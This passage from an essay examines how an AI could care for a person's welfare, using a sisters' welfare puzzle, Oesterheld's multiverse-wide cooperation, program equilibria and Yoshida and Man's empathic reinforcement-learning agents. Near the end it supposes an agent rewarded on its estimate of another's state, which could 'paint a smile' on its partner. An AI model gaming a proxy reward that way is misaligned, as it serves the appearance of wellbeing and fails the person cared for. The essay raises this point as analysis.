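| Beth gives up her job | 1.2 | −1 | 2 | 2.93 and 3.47 | 0.93 and −0.53 |

Both sisters lose if Beth gives up her job, although according to the false report both gain. Alice's own welfare improves, but she loses overall because she cares about Beth. The more she cares about Beth, the more the report misleads her.

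Beth probably misjudged how she would feel, or said what she thought a good sister should say. If she were lying to get her way, she would have to prefer this plan while knowing how it would turn out, which would mean valuing Alice's welfare more than ten times as much as her own. Preventing exaggeration wouldn't help with a misjudgment or a dutiful answer.

If Alice's goal refers to Beth's welfare and Beth's report is only evidence of it, Alice has to allow for the report being wrong. Suppose she thinks Beth's welfare will be either 2, as reported, or −1. She should accept the plan only if she gives the report a probability of more than 0.53. At 0.8 she would accept, but a trial week that revealed the truth would raise her expected score from 1.9 to 2.06, before the loop scales both up. So she has a reason to suggest a trial even though she believes her sister.

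A reliable instrument would remove the difficulty. In the economics puzzle *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other, and have "hedonimeters" on their abdomens. If Beth had a gauge like that, Alice could check it during the trial week instead of asking her, but Alice would still have to predict what it would show after a year.

### Helping strangers you will never meet

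Alice can at least talk to Beth. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, considers agents in parts of the universe so remote that they can never communicate. He starts with a game based on one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without talking, between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Whatever the others do, taking the $5 pays better. But if all of them reason this way they get $5 each, whereas if all of them give they get $38 each. Oesterheld argues that a player should give, because people who think like her will then probably give too. (Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, recommends taking the $5.)

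If the universe is large enough, it probably contains distant agents who reason as we do but want different things. Oesterheld argues that we should help them get what they want when we give up little by doing so, since our helping makes it more likely that agents like them are doing the same for us. To get the full benefit, all the agents should maximize the same weighted sum of everybody's utilities.

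To specify outcomes that strangers also want, we need to know something about what they value. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence from the way evolution and culture shape values. He says perfect knowledge isn't necessary, because people help each other all the time without being able to describe even their own values in detail. But we do need a model of the strangers' values that is accurate enough to use.

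One possible objection is that values are fragile. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, an AI learns every human value except the dislike of boredom, and so replays one perfect experience forever. Oesterheld agrees but thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates the problem, since a world of repetitive happiness is still much better than a world of suffering. He adds that a near miss may not matter if the values of distant agents lie close together, because someone who slightly misses one group's values will probably benefit another group, and helping any of these cooperators is enough.

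That reply doesn't work for an AI that cares about Alice. If the AI makes another patient comfortable instead because its model of her is slightly wrong, it has failed. An agent needs less evidence to cooperate with strangers because it doesn't have to identify anyone in particular.

The size of the possible benefit also affects how much evidence an agent needs. In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent gives up 1 unit of utility to provide others with 100. If there were only a 5% chance that the others wanted what the agent provided, and it did them no harm otherwise, the expected benefit would be 5 units, still more than the agent gives up. When Beth considers giving up her job, she would lose 2 if she were wrong about how she would feel, so the sisters need better evidence.

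Even when it works, this cooperation doesn't require concern for the other agent's experiences. Oesterheld distinguishes between having another's welfare among one's goals and helping the other to further one's existing goals. His argument gives no reason to help young children or animals, because most or all of them don't reason in the required way, but he says he cares about them anyway.

### Players who can read each other's code

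Game theorists have studied the opposite situation, in which the players have each other's source code. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses whether to cooperate. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switched to any other program, the other player's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

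Comparing the programs' text is fragile, since one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs refuse to cooperate. Researchers have therefore designed programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them.

Each program can use the other's code to predict what it will do, and the payoff table already specifies what each outcome is worth to each player, so neither program needs to know anything about the other player's feelings. Alice and Beth, by contrast, trust each other to cooperate but don't know the payoffs. If Alice could read Beth's code, she could check that Beth wasn't deceiving her. But to find out whether Beth would be happy at home, she would have to work out which parts of the code corresponded to happiness and predict a year of Beth's life.

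Players who care enough about each other can also cooperate without having each other's source code. If each player gives the other's payoff a weight of more than two-thirds, cooperating is better whatever the other does. For instance, if the other player cooperates, a weight of 0.7 makes cooperating worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, compared with 5 for defecting. Here too, the players have to know what each outcome is worth to the other.

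### Seeing that another agent is hungry

An agent could know exactly how another was feeling and still not help. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested this with simulated agents, in a set-up inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

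Reinforcement learning rewarded the Possessor for reducing its drive, a number that grows as an agent's energy moves further from its ideal level. Yoshida and Man compared four versions.

| Version | Can it see the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive count as part of its own? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
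| Affective empathy | No | Yes, with a weight of 0.5 | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes, with a weight of 0.5 | Passed food mainly when the Partner needed it |

Only the versions with affective empathy kept both agents fed for long. The results split the same way when the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor, and when two agents moved around a field and could rescue each other after an injury.

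Yoshida and Man call these findings preliminary, and the main one follows almost directly from the design. The first two versions earned nothing for feeding the Partner and lost a chance to eat whenever they did, so eating was always at least as good for them. The comparison between the last two versions is more informative. The version with concern but no information helped wastefully, and adding information made the help more selective. A pain monitor would improve an AI's care for Alice only if the AI already had a goal that referred to her.

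In these experiments, the simulator supplied the Partner's true energy level, which nobody can supply for Alice. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, replaced the true energy level with an expression, five numbers that each agent displays and that depend on its internal state. The Possessor sees its own expression and knows its own state, so it can learn to infer the state from the expression. It then estimates the Partner's drive from the Partner's expression and adds that estimate to its own drive. Yoshida and Man report that the Possessor learned to help as it got better at reading expressions.

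This is a small working example of an agent that uses outward evidence in place of another's internal state. It works because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same fixed rule for turning states into expressions. If a stoical Partner's expression suggested only half its real shortage of energy, the Possessor would estimate the Partner's drive at a quarter of its true value, because drive is the square of the shortage. The Possessor's training would not reveal the mistake, because the Possessor learns only from its own case and never checks its estimates against the Partner's actual state.

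The Possessor's reward also depends on its estimate of the Partner's drive, not on the drive itself. This did no harm here because the Possessor could change the Partner's expression only by feeding the Partner. An agent that could paint a smile on its partner could have earned the reward that way instead.

Beth can probably learn something about Alice's pain by remembering how she herself looked and sounded when she was hurt. This is risky even between sisters, because people given identical laser pulses rate the pain very differently. An AI has no face that winces in pain, so it cannot learn to read Alice by studying itself. It would have to learn from other people's faces and from what they said they felt.
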